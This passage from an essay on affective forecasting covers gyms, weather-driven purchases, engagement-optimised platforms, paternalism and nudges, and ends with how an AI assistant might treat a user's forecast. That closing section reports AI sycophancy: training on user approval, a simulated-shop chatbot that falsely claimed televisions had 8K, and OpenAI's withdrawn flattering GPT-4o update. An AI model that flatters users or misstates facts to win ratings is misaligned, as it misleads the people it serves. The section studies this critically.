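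The remedy depends on the mistake. Contracts that expire unless the member renews them would protect both procrastinators and people who forget they are still paying. Easier cancellation would help only the procrastinators. Neither change would help a member who goes once a week but believes she goes three times. A monthly bill showing what each visit cost might help her more.

### Buying for today's weather

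Sales of winter clothes come closer to testing whether people mispredict their enjoyment. *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang, 2007) looks for the bias in orders for cold-weather items. A customer who orders a coat on a freezing day may overestimate how much she will want it in ordinary weather, which would make her more likely to return it.

Conlin and colleagues estimated that when the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F (about 17°C) lower, the probability of a return rose by 3.95 per cent, a small effect for a large change in temperature. But returns undercount mistakes, because people also keep things they regret buying when sending them back is a nuisance. Self-control and forgetting don't easily explain why the weather on the day of the order should matter. However, cold days might bring in a larger share of impulsive shoppers, who would return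 more of their purchases whatever the weather.

A seller who gives refunds gains little from these mistakes, and may lose money on postage and handling. The seller profits only when customers keep a coat they wouldn't have ordered on a milder day.

Cars are harder to return. *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases* (Busse, Pope and colleagues, 2015) found, in data on more than 40 million vehicle transactions, that the weather at the time of purchase strongly affected whether people bought a convertible or a four-wheel drive. A car lasts for years, through every season, so the weather on one day should hardly affect the choice.

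Busse and colleagues discuss several biases that could affect such a purchase. Under projection bias, a buyer who enjoys driving with the roof down in May expects to enjoy it nearly as much in November. Under present bias, she may correctly predict that she won't, but care too much about this weekend. Sunshine may also draw her attention to the roof and away from the small boot, which resembles the focusing illusion. Present bias is the only one of the three that doesn't involve mispredicting her enjoyment. It is hard to separate these explanations using sales records alone, because nobody asked the buyers how much they expected to enjoy the car, or how much they did.

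How much dealers gain is also unclear. If the buyer would otherwise have bought a saloon from the same dealer, the mistake earns the dealer only the difference in profit between the two cars.

### When more use means less satisfaction

A gym that charges a flat fee profits most from members who pay but don't come. Websites funded by advertising benefit when people stay, and many choose what to show by predicting what will hold attention. Their defenders usually say that people stay because they like what they see.

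*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that this inference can fail even when a platform cares only about its users' welfare. It compares the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. Refilling it might have been right if the bowl had held salad.

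In their model, two "selves" share control of a user. One is impulsive, and the other is thoughtful and looks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the thoughtful self's preferences as what the person really wants. The user sees one item after another, such as posts or videos:

1. Each item is worth v on average to the thoughtful self, as long as that self still wants to be there. Spending the same time elsewhere would be worth W.
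2. After each item, the thoughtful self wants to continue with probability q. Otherwise it has had enough, and further items are worth nothing to it.
3. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the thoughtful self decides whether to leave.

The user sees 1/(1 − q) wanted items on average. Once she has had enough, she sees another p/(1 − p) items before she manages to leave. Her net benefit from a visit is therefore:

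(v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p)

The first part is what she gains from the items she wanted, and the second is the time she loses on the rest. The table uses invented values, with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Platform | p | q | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Total | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.90 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| More worthwhile | 0.50 | 0.95 | 20 | 1 | 21 | 19 |
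| More gripping | 0.90 | 0.90 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| Extremely gripping | 0.95 | 0.90 | 10 | 19 | 29 | −9 |

Suppose the platform tests two changes to the original version, and both nearly double the length of a visit. They look almost equally successful, but one doubles the user's benefit and the other removes nearly all of it. Features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, can have either effect, depending on what the next video is.

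In the model, the visit in the last row of the table would never take place, because the thoughtful self correctly foresees that it would lose 9 points and the user stays away. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts. If a platform kept making its content more gripping, visits would grow longer until people left.

The thoughtful self makes no forecasting error, so these users' problem is self-control rather than prediction. A user who did mispredict could fare worse, since users who know their weakness can at least decide not to start. If she believed that p was 0.50 when it was 0.95, she would expect to gain 9 points from each visit but would lose 9 instead, and she would keep coming back as long as she didn't notice. A platform that earned money from her time would then be exploiting a mistaken prediction in the sense defined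 here.

The model also can't show how common harmful platforms are. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments by Tromholt and by Allcott and others in which people stopped using social media because researchers asked or paid them to. They didn't appear less happy afterwards, and some appeared happier. This suggests that for some people the net benefit of social media is close to zero or negative. To find out whether those people had mispredicted, researchers would also need to know how they had expected to feel without it.

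### What Twitter users said they wanted to see

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's algorithm picked with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from.

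The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to react to them, for example by replying or lingering for two minutes. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the tweets it chose differed from the latest ones.

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
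| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of those opponents afterwards | −0.17 |

Both lists depended on whom the user had chosen to follow, but comparing the algorithm's list with the latest tweets isolates what the algorithm added. Milli and colleagues had predicted that the algorithm's choices would make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, since Twitter wants people to return. Readers instead reported more of all four emotions, so the effect on their mood is hard to describe as simply good or bad.

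Users also rated whether they wanted more tweets like each one they saw, and they did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm had picked. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. Time spent is therefore a poor measure of what users say they want, at least for political tweets.

The researchers then built a third list from the tweets each person said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility to opponents, but it may also have contained more tweets that agreed with the reader's views, which would be a drawback of ranking by stated preference.

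Stated preferences can be mistaken too. Someone who says he wants to see more tweets about science is partly predicting that he will enjoy them, and he may find them dull. The study measured users' reactions to individual tweets, not their mood after an hour of scrolling. Participants also didn't predict how Twitter would make them feel, so the study can't show whether users are wrong about that. Its results describe the algorithm Twitter used in early 2023, before the company became X.

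### The time and effort that AI saves

People can also mispredict how useful a product will be. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied how Americans use AI chatbots for small tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or writing a thank-you message. One group predicted how long the tasks would take and how much mental effort they would need, with and without AI. Another group did the tasks, with some people randomly assigned to use a chatbot.

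| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds without AI | 99.0 | 93.7 |
| Seconds with AI | 43.3 | 86.2 |
| Seconds saved | 55.7 | 7.5 |
| Effort without AI (7-point scale) | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Effort saved | 0.90 | 0.62 |

People knew roughly how long they would take by themselves but expected the chatbot to be twice as fast as it was. The real saving of 7.5 seconds was too small to distinguish from zero, and on the easier versions of the tasks AI made people 10 seconds slower. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have long surpassed, but a better model might not change the result much because people spent more than half of their time writing the prompt.

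These results concern time and effort, not happiness. Someone may enjoy using a chatbot even when it saves no time. The error about effort resembles the impact bias, since people expected unaided work to be harder than others found it. But, as in the dating game study, the predictions and outcomes came from different groups.

Using AI didn't correct the mistake about time. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks with or without AI, then let them choose whether to use it on two more. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5 per cent of the later tasks, compared with 27.7 per cent for those who had started without it. Those who had started with AI were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster. Like the driving test candidates who had failed before, they didn't seem to learn from the experience. The experiment lasted only one session,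 though, so people might still learn over weeks of use.

Whether AI companies profit from this mistake depends on how they charge. A company that charges for each request earns money from every needless one. Under a flat monthly fee, a needless request uses the company's computing power and brings in no extra revenue, although people may subscribe because they overestimate how much time they will save.

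People also underestimated how often they would use AI. They predicted using it for 33 per cent of the tasks, but a separate group given the choice used it for 47 per cent. The gym members made the opposite mistake of overestimating their use, which leads people to pay for flat-rate contracts they don't need. Someone who underestimates her use may instead choose to pay per request and get a larger bill than she expected.

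## When a mistaken prediction justifies interference

A man with gangrene refuses to have his leg amputated because he is sure that he would be miserable without it. He asks for antibiotics instead, although his doctor has told him that they will probably fail and that the result could be catastrophic. Levy (2012), in *Forced to be free?*, uses a case like this to argue that doctors should sometimes put pressure on patients. The argument for correcting the man has five premises:

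1. People mispredict their feelings.
2. These errors make their choices worse.
3. People's wellbeing consists in their feelings, or depends mainly on them.
4. Someone else would predict this man's feelings better than he does.
5. The gain from correcting him outweighs the cost to his freedom.

"Correcting" could mean telling him how amputees feel, presenting the choice so that he is more likely to accept, or operating against his will.

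People mispredict their feelings, but the size of the error depends on the question, and the errors only sometimes change what they choose. Levy overstates the case when he says people tend to adapt to disability, since at least one large analysis of panel surveys found no recovery on average. The doctor can tell the man refusing amputation that he will probably feel better than he expects, but not that he will feel as he did before. If the man is refusing because he fears dying under anaesthetic, his mistake about life as an amputee doesn't affect his choice.

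### What makes a life go well

Hedonists believe a person's life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. On this view, someone who mispredicts their future feelings also mispredicts their wellbeing.

Desire theorists believe that a person's life goes well when he gets what he wants, and many count only the desires he would have if he knew the facts. If the man wants to keep his leg only because he expects to be miserable without it, he might lose that desire after meeting a few contented amputees. If he wants to keep it because he is a dancer, meeting them might not change his mind.

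According to objective-list theories, some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Robert Nozick's experience machine thought experiment makes this plausible. Nozick imagines someone who floats in a tank for life while a machine gives him wonderful experiences. Many people feel that he is missing something, even though he never notices.

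All three theories probably favour the amputation, because dying would deprive the man of his future pleasures, most of what he wants and most of what could be on any list of goods. They disagree more about losses, such as a colostomy, that people get used to but would still sacrifice a lot to undo. The premise about wellbeing is therefore safer for choices like picking an ice cream, which people mostly want to enjoy, than for choices like whether to nurse a dying parent, when they may not be thinking about enjoyment at all.

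Gligorov (2009), in *Reconsidering the Impact of Affective Forecasting*, thinks the research can't guide policy, because it shows only that the things people value, such as health and wealth, are not what makes them happy. Few people would conclude from this that governments should stop promoting health. She is right that a policy needs a view about what is worth having as well as data about moods. But her claim that the research leaves nothing to base predictions on goes too far, because unemployment and chronic pain do make people feel worse for years.

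### When people want too little

People's desires can shrink to fit what they can get. Philosophers call such desires adaptive preferences. The political theorist Jon Elster compared people who have them to the fox in the fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have been poor or oppressed for years may learn to be content with very little, so their contentment is a poor measure of how well they are doing. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum instead judge how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be, and Nussbaum has drawn up a list of capabilities that she thinks everyone should have.

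Suppose a woman whose family kept her out of school says that she doesn't want to read. If she is cheerful, a hedonist has little reason to think that she is missing anything. A desire theorist can reply that she would want to read if she had grown up with the chance. But as *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* points out, stricter tests for which desires count make it easier to justify overriding people's actual desires. Anyone who dislikes the woman's answer can claim that it isn't what she really wants.

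Offering her free classes avoids much of this difficulty, because nobody has to decide on her behalf which desire is the real one. She can stay at home if she never wanted to read, or go if she had only given up hope.

The same suspicion could apply to patients who say they are happy. If dialysis patients are like the fox, healthy people may be right that dialysis is terrible. But the fox talks himself out of wanting the grapes, whereas the patients studied by Riis and colleagues still valued health and even overestimated how happy it would make them.

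### Would anyone else predict better?

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that even the most ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. In *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin says Mill makes two arguments against interference. One is that it usually does more harm than good, and the other is that free choice is valuable in itself. Dworkin notes that the first supports only a presumption against interfering. That presumption would be weaker if someone else could predict a person's feelings better than that person could.

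Knowing how one feels now is different from knowing how one will feel in two years. Gligorov argues that a doctor may predict a patient's future feelings better than the patient can, because the doctor has watched earlier patients recover and doesn't have to imagine being ill herself. Gligorov adds that studies have found the impact bias only in people's forecasts for themselves.

People can also misjudge how happy others are. By 2009, research had already found that students overestimated how much happier other students would be in California. The Happier Lives Institute describes two other studies. In one, by Walsh and Ayton, healthy people rated their own happiness at 6.3 on a scale from 1 to 9 and expected people with chronic conditions such as asthma or diabetes to rate theirs at 3.9, but those people rated it at 5.9. In the other, donors thought homeless people would rate their psychological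 needs, such as a sense of purpose, at 6.81 out of 10 and their physical needs at 8.84. Homeless people rated both at about 8.5.

Doctors have more experience than students or donors, but health professionals also underestimate disabled people's quality of life, perhaps because they see patients mainly when something has gone wrong. *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting* (Barkan, 2024) describes oncologists who rejected a 30-day course of a kidney cancer drug as inhumane because it had no breaks. Their patients reportedly preferred it to three ten-day courses with two months of rest after each. But Barkan heard this from a representative of the company promoting the 30-day drug, so it is weak evidence that the doctors were wrong.

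Barkan also tested whether people make larger errors for others than for themselves. In her first study, 120 students considered 16 pairs of identical gambles, each with an even chance of winning or losing points. The first gamble in each pair was required. Before playing it, students planned whether they would accept the second gamble after a win and after a loss. After seeing the result, they could change their minds. Some decided for themselves, while others decided as they thought a regular student or a close friend would. The table shows how often they accepted the second gamble.

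| Deciding as | After a win: planned | After a win: revised | After a loss: planned | After a loss: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 63% | 56% | 58% | 65% |
| A regular student | 68% | 47% | 44% | 65% |
| A close friend | 42% | 62% | 68% | 52% |

Students changed their decisions least when they decided for themselves, and Barkan concludes that people make smaller forecasting errors about themselves than about others. But no friend played the gambles or reported a feeling. The "revised" figures for friends are only the students' second guesses, so they can't show whether the first guesses were wrong. The conclusion also doesn't fit a second study of 167 students, in which the shifts were clearer for people deciding for themselves than for those deciding as a friend. And a decision to gamble is at best an indirect measure of a feeling.

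A proper test would ask patients and their doctors to predict how each patient will feel after treatment, then ask the patients how they do feel. The speed-dating experiment comes closer, since a stranger's rating of a date helped women predict their own enjoyment better than the man's profile did. It suggests that someone who has lost a leg would be the best person to correct the man with gangrene.

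But an amputee can tell the man what it is like. If the man could learn what the outsider knows, that is a reason to inform him, and a reason to override him only if he wouldn't use the information. People sometimes don't use the better information, as when the women on the speed dates preferred the less useful profile.

### How much interference a mistake permits

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, also by Dworkin, defines a paternalistic act as one that interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, and only because of a belief that it will be good for them. Operating on the man against his will would meet all three conditions. Introducing him to an amputee would not, because it doesn't limit what he can do. Lying to him about the antibiotics would be paternalistic even if nobody touched him.

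Philosophers distinguish soft from hard paternalism by whether the person is choosing knowingly and voluntarily. In Mill's example, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him in a language he understands. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him go if he knows and still wants to cross. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defended the soft view.

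A weak paternalist interferes with the means people choose when those means would defeat their own ends. She would make someone who cares more about safety than comfort wear a seat belt. A strong paternalist also interferes with ends she thinks are mistaken. She would override a motorcyclist's preference for the wind in his hair over safety.

If the man with gangrene wants above all to be happy, his false forecast leads him to choose the wrong means, and a weak paternalist could justify forcing the operation on him. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, describes the soft view as allowing interference only when a choice is not "substantially voluntary", so a soft paternalist would have to decide whether the false forecast makes the man's choice less than voluntary. If every mistaken forecast did that, hardly any important choice would be voluntary, because nearly everyone makes such mistakes.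 A better parallel with the bridge is to tell the man what the research shows and respect his decision if he still refuses.

Rosamond Rhodes and James Strain compare forecasting errors to a psychological distortion that takes away a patient's capacity to decide, and they think this may justify some paternalism. Gligorov replies that a patient can understand his diagnosis, apply it to himself and give reasons that fit his values while still mispredicting his mood. She also argues that force can't restore his autonomy, because nobody can cure him of the impact bias and then ask him again, as a doctor can with depression. She is too pessimistic about correcting the bias, since written forecasts and other people's reports seem to help, but that is another reason to try information before force.

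Levy wants doctors to do more than inform patients, while leaving the final decision to them. He argues that informed consent exists to help patients live by their own values, so a doctor who challenges a mistaken refusal can increase a patient's autonomy. He doubts gentler methods are enough. Teaching people to avoid biases has had limited success, and a few days to reconsider may not help, because people come to see whatever they have chosen as much better than what they rejected.

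Levy also points out that patients are often stressed and tired, which impairs their reasoning. But stress and tiredness also make them easier to push into the wrong treatment. Pressure works just as well on a patient who has a good reason he can't put into words as on one who has mispredicted how he will feel. A doctor who asks the man what he expects life as an amputee to be like, and then questions the answer, is less likely to push him into the wrong choice than one who keeps telling him to sign.

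In *Against Autonomy*, Conly goes further and defends government coercion. She argues that people are so often irrational that their free choices defeat their own goals, and that preventing some of those choices would help them. Followers of Kant usually reject this however large the benefit, because they think forcing a rational adult treats him as a mere means to his own good. Others consider making one's own decisions part of a good life. They can accept interference, but they must weigh the loss of control against any happiness the interference brings.

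### Nudges and their critics

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein propose nudges as a middle course. A nudge predictably changes what people do by changing how options are presented, without removing any of them or significantly changing economic incentives. A cafeteria might put fruit at eye level, or an employer might enrol its staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. A doctor will also get more people to accept an operation by saying that 90 per cent of patients survive it than by saying that 10 per cent die.

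Thaler and Sunstein argue that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria, for example, has to arrange its food somehow, so it may as well choose the arrangement that helps people get what they themselves want, while still letting anyone who prefers cake choose it.

Critics object that many nudges are hidden, or work because people reason badly. The pension default succeeds partly because people tend to leave things as they are, and it doesn't help them think better about retirement. But nudges may not need to be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a study of end-of-life care in which a default worked just as well when people knew it had been chosen for its effect.

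A person may take cake when the cake is in front and fruit when the fruit is in front. The economist Robert Sugden sees no reason to suppose that she has a hidden "true" preference that one arrangement satisfies. She may want different things in different settings.

Forecasting research partly answers Sugden. If a woman predicts that a flat will make her miserable and then enjoys living there, her prediction was wrong, whether or not her preferences are consistent. But this shows that she chose badly only if she was choosing for the sake of her later enjoyment, so this answer to Sugden works only where the premise about wellbeing holds.

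The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman doubt that planners know enough to help. To design a good nudge, an official would have to know what people want, how large their errors are and how those errors interact. For example, a student might overcome her procrastination only because she overestimates how much she will enjoy winning a prize. An official who corrected her forecast but not her procrastination would make her worse off.

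Rizzo and Whitman argue that the people who correct others have biases too. An official who works on pensions all day may fall for the focusing illusion and overrate how much a larger pension adds to happiness. Citizens who are supposed to keep officials in check may not be impartial either. In experiments by Fox and Tannenbaum, people on the left generally supported nudges when the examples had liberal aims and opposed them when the examples had conservative aims, while people on the right did the reverse.

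This objection is stronger against some interventions than others. If an official publishes a mistaken forecast, people can disagree with it. If she bases a default on it, people who don't think about the choice will follow the default. If she requires people to act on it, even those who spot the mistake have to comply.

### Choices that change what a person values

The International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) describes transformative experiences as ones that radically alter a person, for example by changing what they can understand or what they most value. The philosopher L. A. Paul (2019) uses the example of an invitation to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted may recommend it, but nobody can know what being a vampire is like without becoming one.

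Paul thinks having a first child is similar. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) quotes her and the sociologist Kieran Healy as writing that people who are happy with their choice should thank good luck rather than congratulate themselves on a wise decision. *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025) disagrees, arguing that people can decide rationally whether to try for a child.

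If the only problem were that a woman can't imagine parenthood, she could rely on parents' reports of how they feel. But becoming a parent may also change the standard by which she judges her life. Suppose she would rate two possible lives like this, from 0 to 10:

| Judged by | Life without a child | Life with a child |
|---|---|---|
| Her present values | 7 | 4 |
| The values she would have as a parent | 3 | 8 |

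She may predict all four numbers correctly and still not know what to do, because she will approve of whichever life she chooses once she is living it. A relative who presses her to have a child because "you'll be glad you did" may be right, but she would also be glad if she didn't have one. The relative is choosing which set of values should count, not correcting a forecast.

A person's later approval is weak evidence that interfering was right, even when their values stay the same. People come to like a poster more when they can't exchange it, and for the same reason a patient might come to be grateful for an operation that a doctor was wrong to force on him.

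Some philosophers think that a predictable change in values can justify interference. A young man who cares only about his youth may save nothing, although he will probably care about comfort when he is old. He will grow old whether or not he saves, and will then have to live with a choice he no longer agrees with. A woman deciding whether to have children, however, will have a parent's values only if she becomes a parent. So there is a better case for compulsory pension contributions than for pressing anyone to have children.

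### What each kind of correction needs

Even ignoring the loss of freedom, overriding people can do less good than informing them. Suppose 100 patients refuse an operation that would make 70 of them happier by 20 points and the other 30 less happy by 30 points, and the doctor can't tell which are which. Operating on all of them would produce a net gain of 500 points. Now suppose that informing them would persuade half of those who would benefit but only a tenth of those who wouldn't, because patients know things about their own lives that the doctor doesn't. The net gain would be 610 points. Making the operation the default would be less selective. If 60 per cent of those who would benefit and 40 per cent of those who wouldn't went along with it, the net gain would be 480 points.

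| Approach | Operations that help | Operations that harm | Average change per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | 35 | 3 | +6.1 |
| Nudging | 42 | 12 | +4.8 |
| Overriding | 70 | 30 | +5.0 |

The result depends on how accurately the patients judge whether the operation would help them. If information persuaded half of both groups, it would gain only 2.5 points per patient, and overriding them would do twice as much good. But if the operation helped fewer than 60 of the 100, forcing it on everyone would do more harm than good.

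The case for informing people therefore rests mainly on the first two premises, that people mispredict their feelings and that this can lead them to choose badly. The informer also needs accurate information, but doesn't have to predict each person's feelings better than that person can, or settle what wellbeing is. A dancer who cares more about dancing than about his mood can listen to the amputee and still refuse. Informing him barely limits his freedom as long as the information is honest and he can ignore it.

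A nudge needs more support, because it also influences people who haven't thought about their reasons. The option it favours has to be better for most of those people by their own standards, and the others must be able to opt out easily.

Overriding someone's choice is justified only if five conditions hold for that person. He must be wrong about how he will feel, and his choice must depend on that mistake. His feelings must be what matters most in the choice. Whoever overrides him must know better, and he must be unable or unwilling to learn from what they know. The benefit must also be large enough to justify taking the decision away from him. Studies of average errors support the first condition and sometimes the second, but they can't establish the rest for a particular person.

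Briefly restraining a suicidal person who is depressed comes closest to meeting all five. Depression makes people's forecasts of their feelings more pessimistic, and the pessimism seems to fade when they recover. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry suggests that people who know they could become depressed would agree in advance to a short intervention, long enough to find out whether they were ill and to try to treat them. It also leaves the person alive to make later decisions, instead of letting a false forecast lead to an irreversible choice.

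## What an AI assistant should do with a user's prediction

Suppose Ruth wants to leave her job and move to a sunnier city because she expects to be happier there. She asks an AI assistant for a resignation letter and a list of flats. Her request rests on an affective forecast, much like the one students made when they expected Californians to be happier than Midwesterners. The assistant can act on the forecast as it stands or address it first.

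### Four signals that can disagree

The company that builds the assistant could judge its reply to Ruth by any of four signals.

| Signal | When it arrives | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Her instruction | At once | It is only as good as her forecast |
| Her rating of the reply | Minutes later | She hasn't moved yet |
| Her later behaviour, such as moving or using the assistant again | Weeks or months later | People keep doing things they don't enjoy |
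| Her verdict on the move | A year later | She may have come to like what she can't undo |

The verdict comes closest to what Ruth cares about, but it is expensive to collect. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a chatbot service, and about a year later only 439 (37 per cent) answered again. If people whose moves had gone badly were less likely to reply, a company would learn mainly from those whose moves had gone well. Even a complete set of verdicts wouldn't show how Ruth would have felt if she had stayed. Companies have good reason to use ratings, because they cost almost nothing to collect and number in the millions.

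### What training on approval rewards

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model writes responses, people or other models rate them, and training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. When Ruth rates the assistant at the end of the chat, her rating partly reflects how happy she expects to be. Suppose the move will bring her happiness to 62 out of 100 whichever reply she gets, but a frank reply leads her to expect 65 and a rosy one leads her to expect 85. Training on her ratings would favour the rosy reply.

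In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) produced this effect in a simulated shop. The chatbot could see the features and prices of three products, and the shopper, played by a second language model, had to ask about them. The researchers scored each purchase from −1, for a product that lacked what the shopper needed, to 1, for the cheapest suitable one. As they trained the chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose and purchase scores fell below zero. One trained chatbot told a shopper who wanted 8K resolution that two of the televisions had it, but none of the three did.

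The researchers then let the simulated shopper see how the purchase turned out before rating the chat. Satisfaction and the value of the purchases now rose together, and the chatbot now told the shopper that no television had 8K. Liang and colleagues report that real people also did better with the chatbot trained this way.

The remedy is harder to apply to Ruth. A product list shows whether a television has 8K, but there is no such record of how she will feel next year, so a model would have to simulate that too. The assistant would no longer gain from raising her hopes, because its reply couldn't change the simulated outcome. But if the simulation overestimated how much sunshine would add to her happiness, the assistant would too.

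In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. (Sycophancy here means telling users what they want to hear.) The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it trained on. It thinks these ratings and several other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Because OpenAI made the changes together, we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

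OpenAI also relied too much on approval when it decided to release the update. Users in a small trial liked it, and the company sided with them over some expert testers who said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the checks before release measured it. The company has since promised to block releases over such problems even when trial users are pleased. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which means collecting something closer to Ruth's verdict.

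### How people respond to flattery

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or didn't. On a 7-point scale, those whose actions it endorsed were about one point more certain that they had been in the right, and half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated the chatbot's responses 9 per cent higher.

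The harm from flattery can take longer to appear. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. Those with a flattering chatbot felt better after each conversation than those with a neutral one, but reported less satisfaction with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). The difference is small, and they spent no less time with other people. Still, a company that looked only at how people felt after conversations would have concluded that flattery was good for them.

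A lift in mood can also wear off. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared chatbots that sought a relationship with the user to chatbots that avoided one. The relationship-seeking chatbots made people feel about 2.5 percentage points more positive in the moment, but this benefit shrank over a month, and people's longer-term wellbeing did not improve.

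In its first statement, OpenAI also promised users more control, including a choice of personalities. That may not help much, because users choosing a personality are again predicting what will be good for them from how it feels now. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6 per cent wanted to keep talking to the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

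More flattery doesn't always earn higher ratings, however. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people's ratings of quality rose as responses went from critical to affirming, then fell when responses became sycophantic. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that people were more satisfied with a baseline assistant (4.41) than with one instructed to be objective (3.76) or with either of two flattering versions. Training on approval may therefore produce an assistant that agrees with Ruth in a measured tone, which is harder to spot than gushing.

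### What a forecast says about one person

To do more than agree with Ruth, an assistant needs some idea of how she will feel. Her own forecast is evidence, but its strength depends on how closely people's forecasts correlate with their later feelings. Across the studies that Mathieu and Gosling reanalysed, the average correlation was .28.

Suppose people who make a move like Ruth's later rate their happiness at 60 on average, with a standard deviation of 15. Their forecasts average 75, with the same standard deviation. Ruth forecasts 90, one standard deviation above the average forecast. If r is the correlation between forecast and later happiness, the best guess for someone whose forecast is z standard deviations above average is that their later happiness will be r × z standard deviations above average. With r = .28, the best guess for Ruth is 60 + .28 × 15, or about 64.

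The standard deviation around this guess is √(1 − r²) times the original. With r at .28, it falls only 4 per cent, from 15 to 14.4. If feelings follow a bell curve, 39 per cent of people who make the same forecast as Ruth will be less happy than the average mover. Even a correlation of .8, far higher than researchers usually find, would leave 60 per cent of the original standard deviation.

An assistant could use her forecast in several ways. The last column shows the typical error if it treated every mover the same way.

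| What the assistant does | Guess for Ruth | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the forecast | 90 | 23 |
| Subtracts the average error of 15 points | 75 | 18 |
| Ignores the forecast and gives everyone the average | 60 | 15 |
| Starts from the average and adds .28 of her difference from other forecasters | 64 | 14.4 |

Subtracting the known bias from each forecast makes the group's average exactly right, but it predicts individuals less accurately than ignoring their forecasts. It puts Ruth 15 points above other movers, although her unusually high forecast justifies only about 4. Even the best rule is barely more accurate than predicting the same number for everyone. An assistant that has read all the research on the impact bias can therefore tell Ruth that people like her usually expect too much, but very little about whether she is an exception.

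She needs to know whether she would be happier there than here, rather than how she would compare with other movers. On these figures, the chance that moving is better is about 84 per cent if staying would leave her at 50, and about even if staying would leave her at 64. How bad her present life is may matter more than how good she imagines the new one will be. She knows more about her present life than the assistant does, although if she is gloomy by temperament, some of her gloom will persist after the move.

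### Do machines predict better?

*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four language models could guess people's present life satisfaction from facts about them, using survey data on 64,000 people in 64 countries. On a scale from 1 to 10, the models' guesses were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average. Ordinary regression, which had learned from other people's answers in the same survey, was off by 1.37.

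The models' predictions were least accurate for the least satisfied people, whom bad advice could harm most. The models also gave too little weight to income and to how free people felt, and most gave too much to education. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that models learn what people write about a good life, which may differ from what is associated with being satisfied. That could matter to Ruth, because many people have written that they would be happier in the sun.

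Those models are now old. In September 2026, Powdthavee (*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, 2026) gave six newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the profiles of 93,901 people. The models correctly predicted that richer people tend to be more satisfied and that poorer people differ more from one another. But people within the same income group differed far more than the models predicted. The standard deviation was 2.17 for their answers and between 0.86 and 1.64 for the models' predictions.

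Predictions can be good even when they are less spread out than people's real answers. The best predictions have only r times the spread of the answers, where r is the correlation between the two, for the same reason that the best guess for Ruth was only 4 points above average. If a model's predictions correlate .4 with people's answers, they should have 60 per cent less spread. That is about the largest compression Powdthavee found, and regression also compressed the predictions. But if the assistant tells Ruth "7 out of 10" without giving the range, she will probably think the prediction is more precise than it is.

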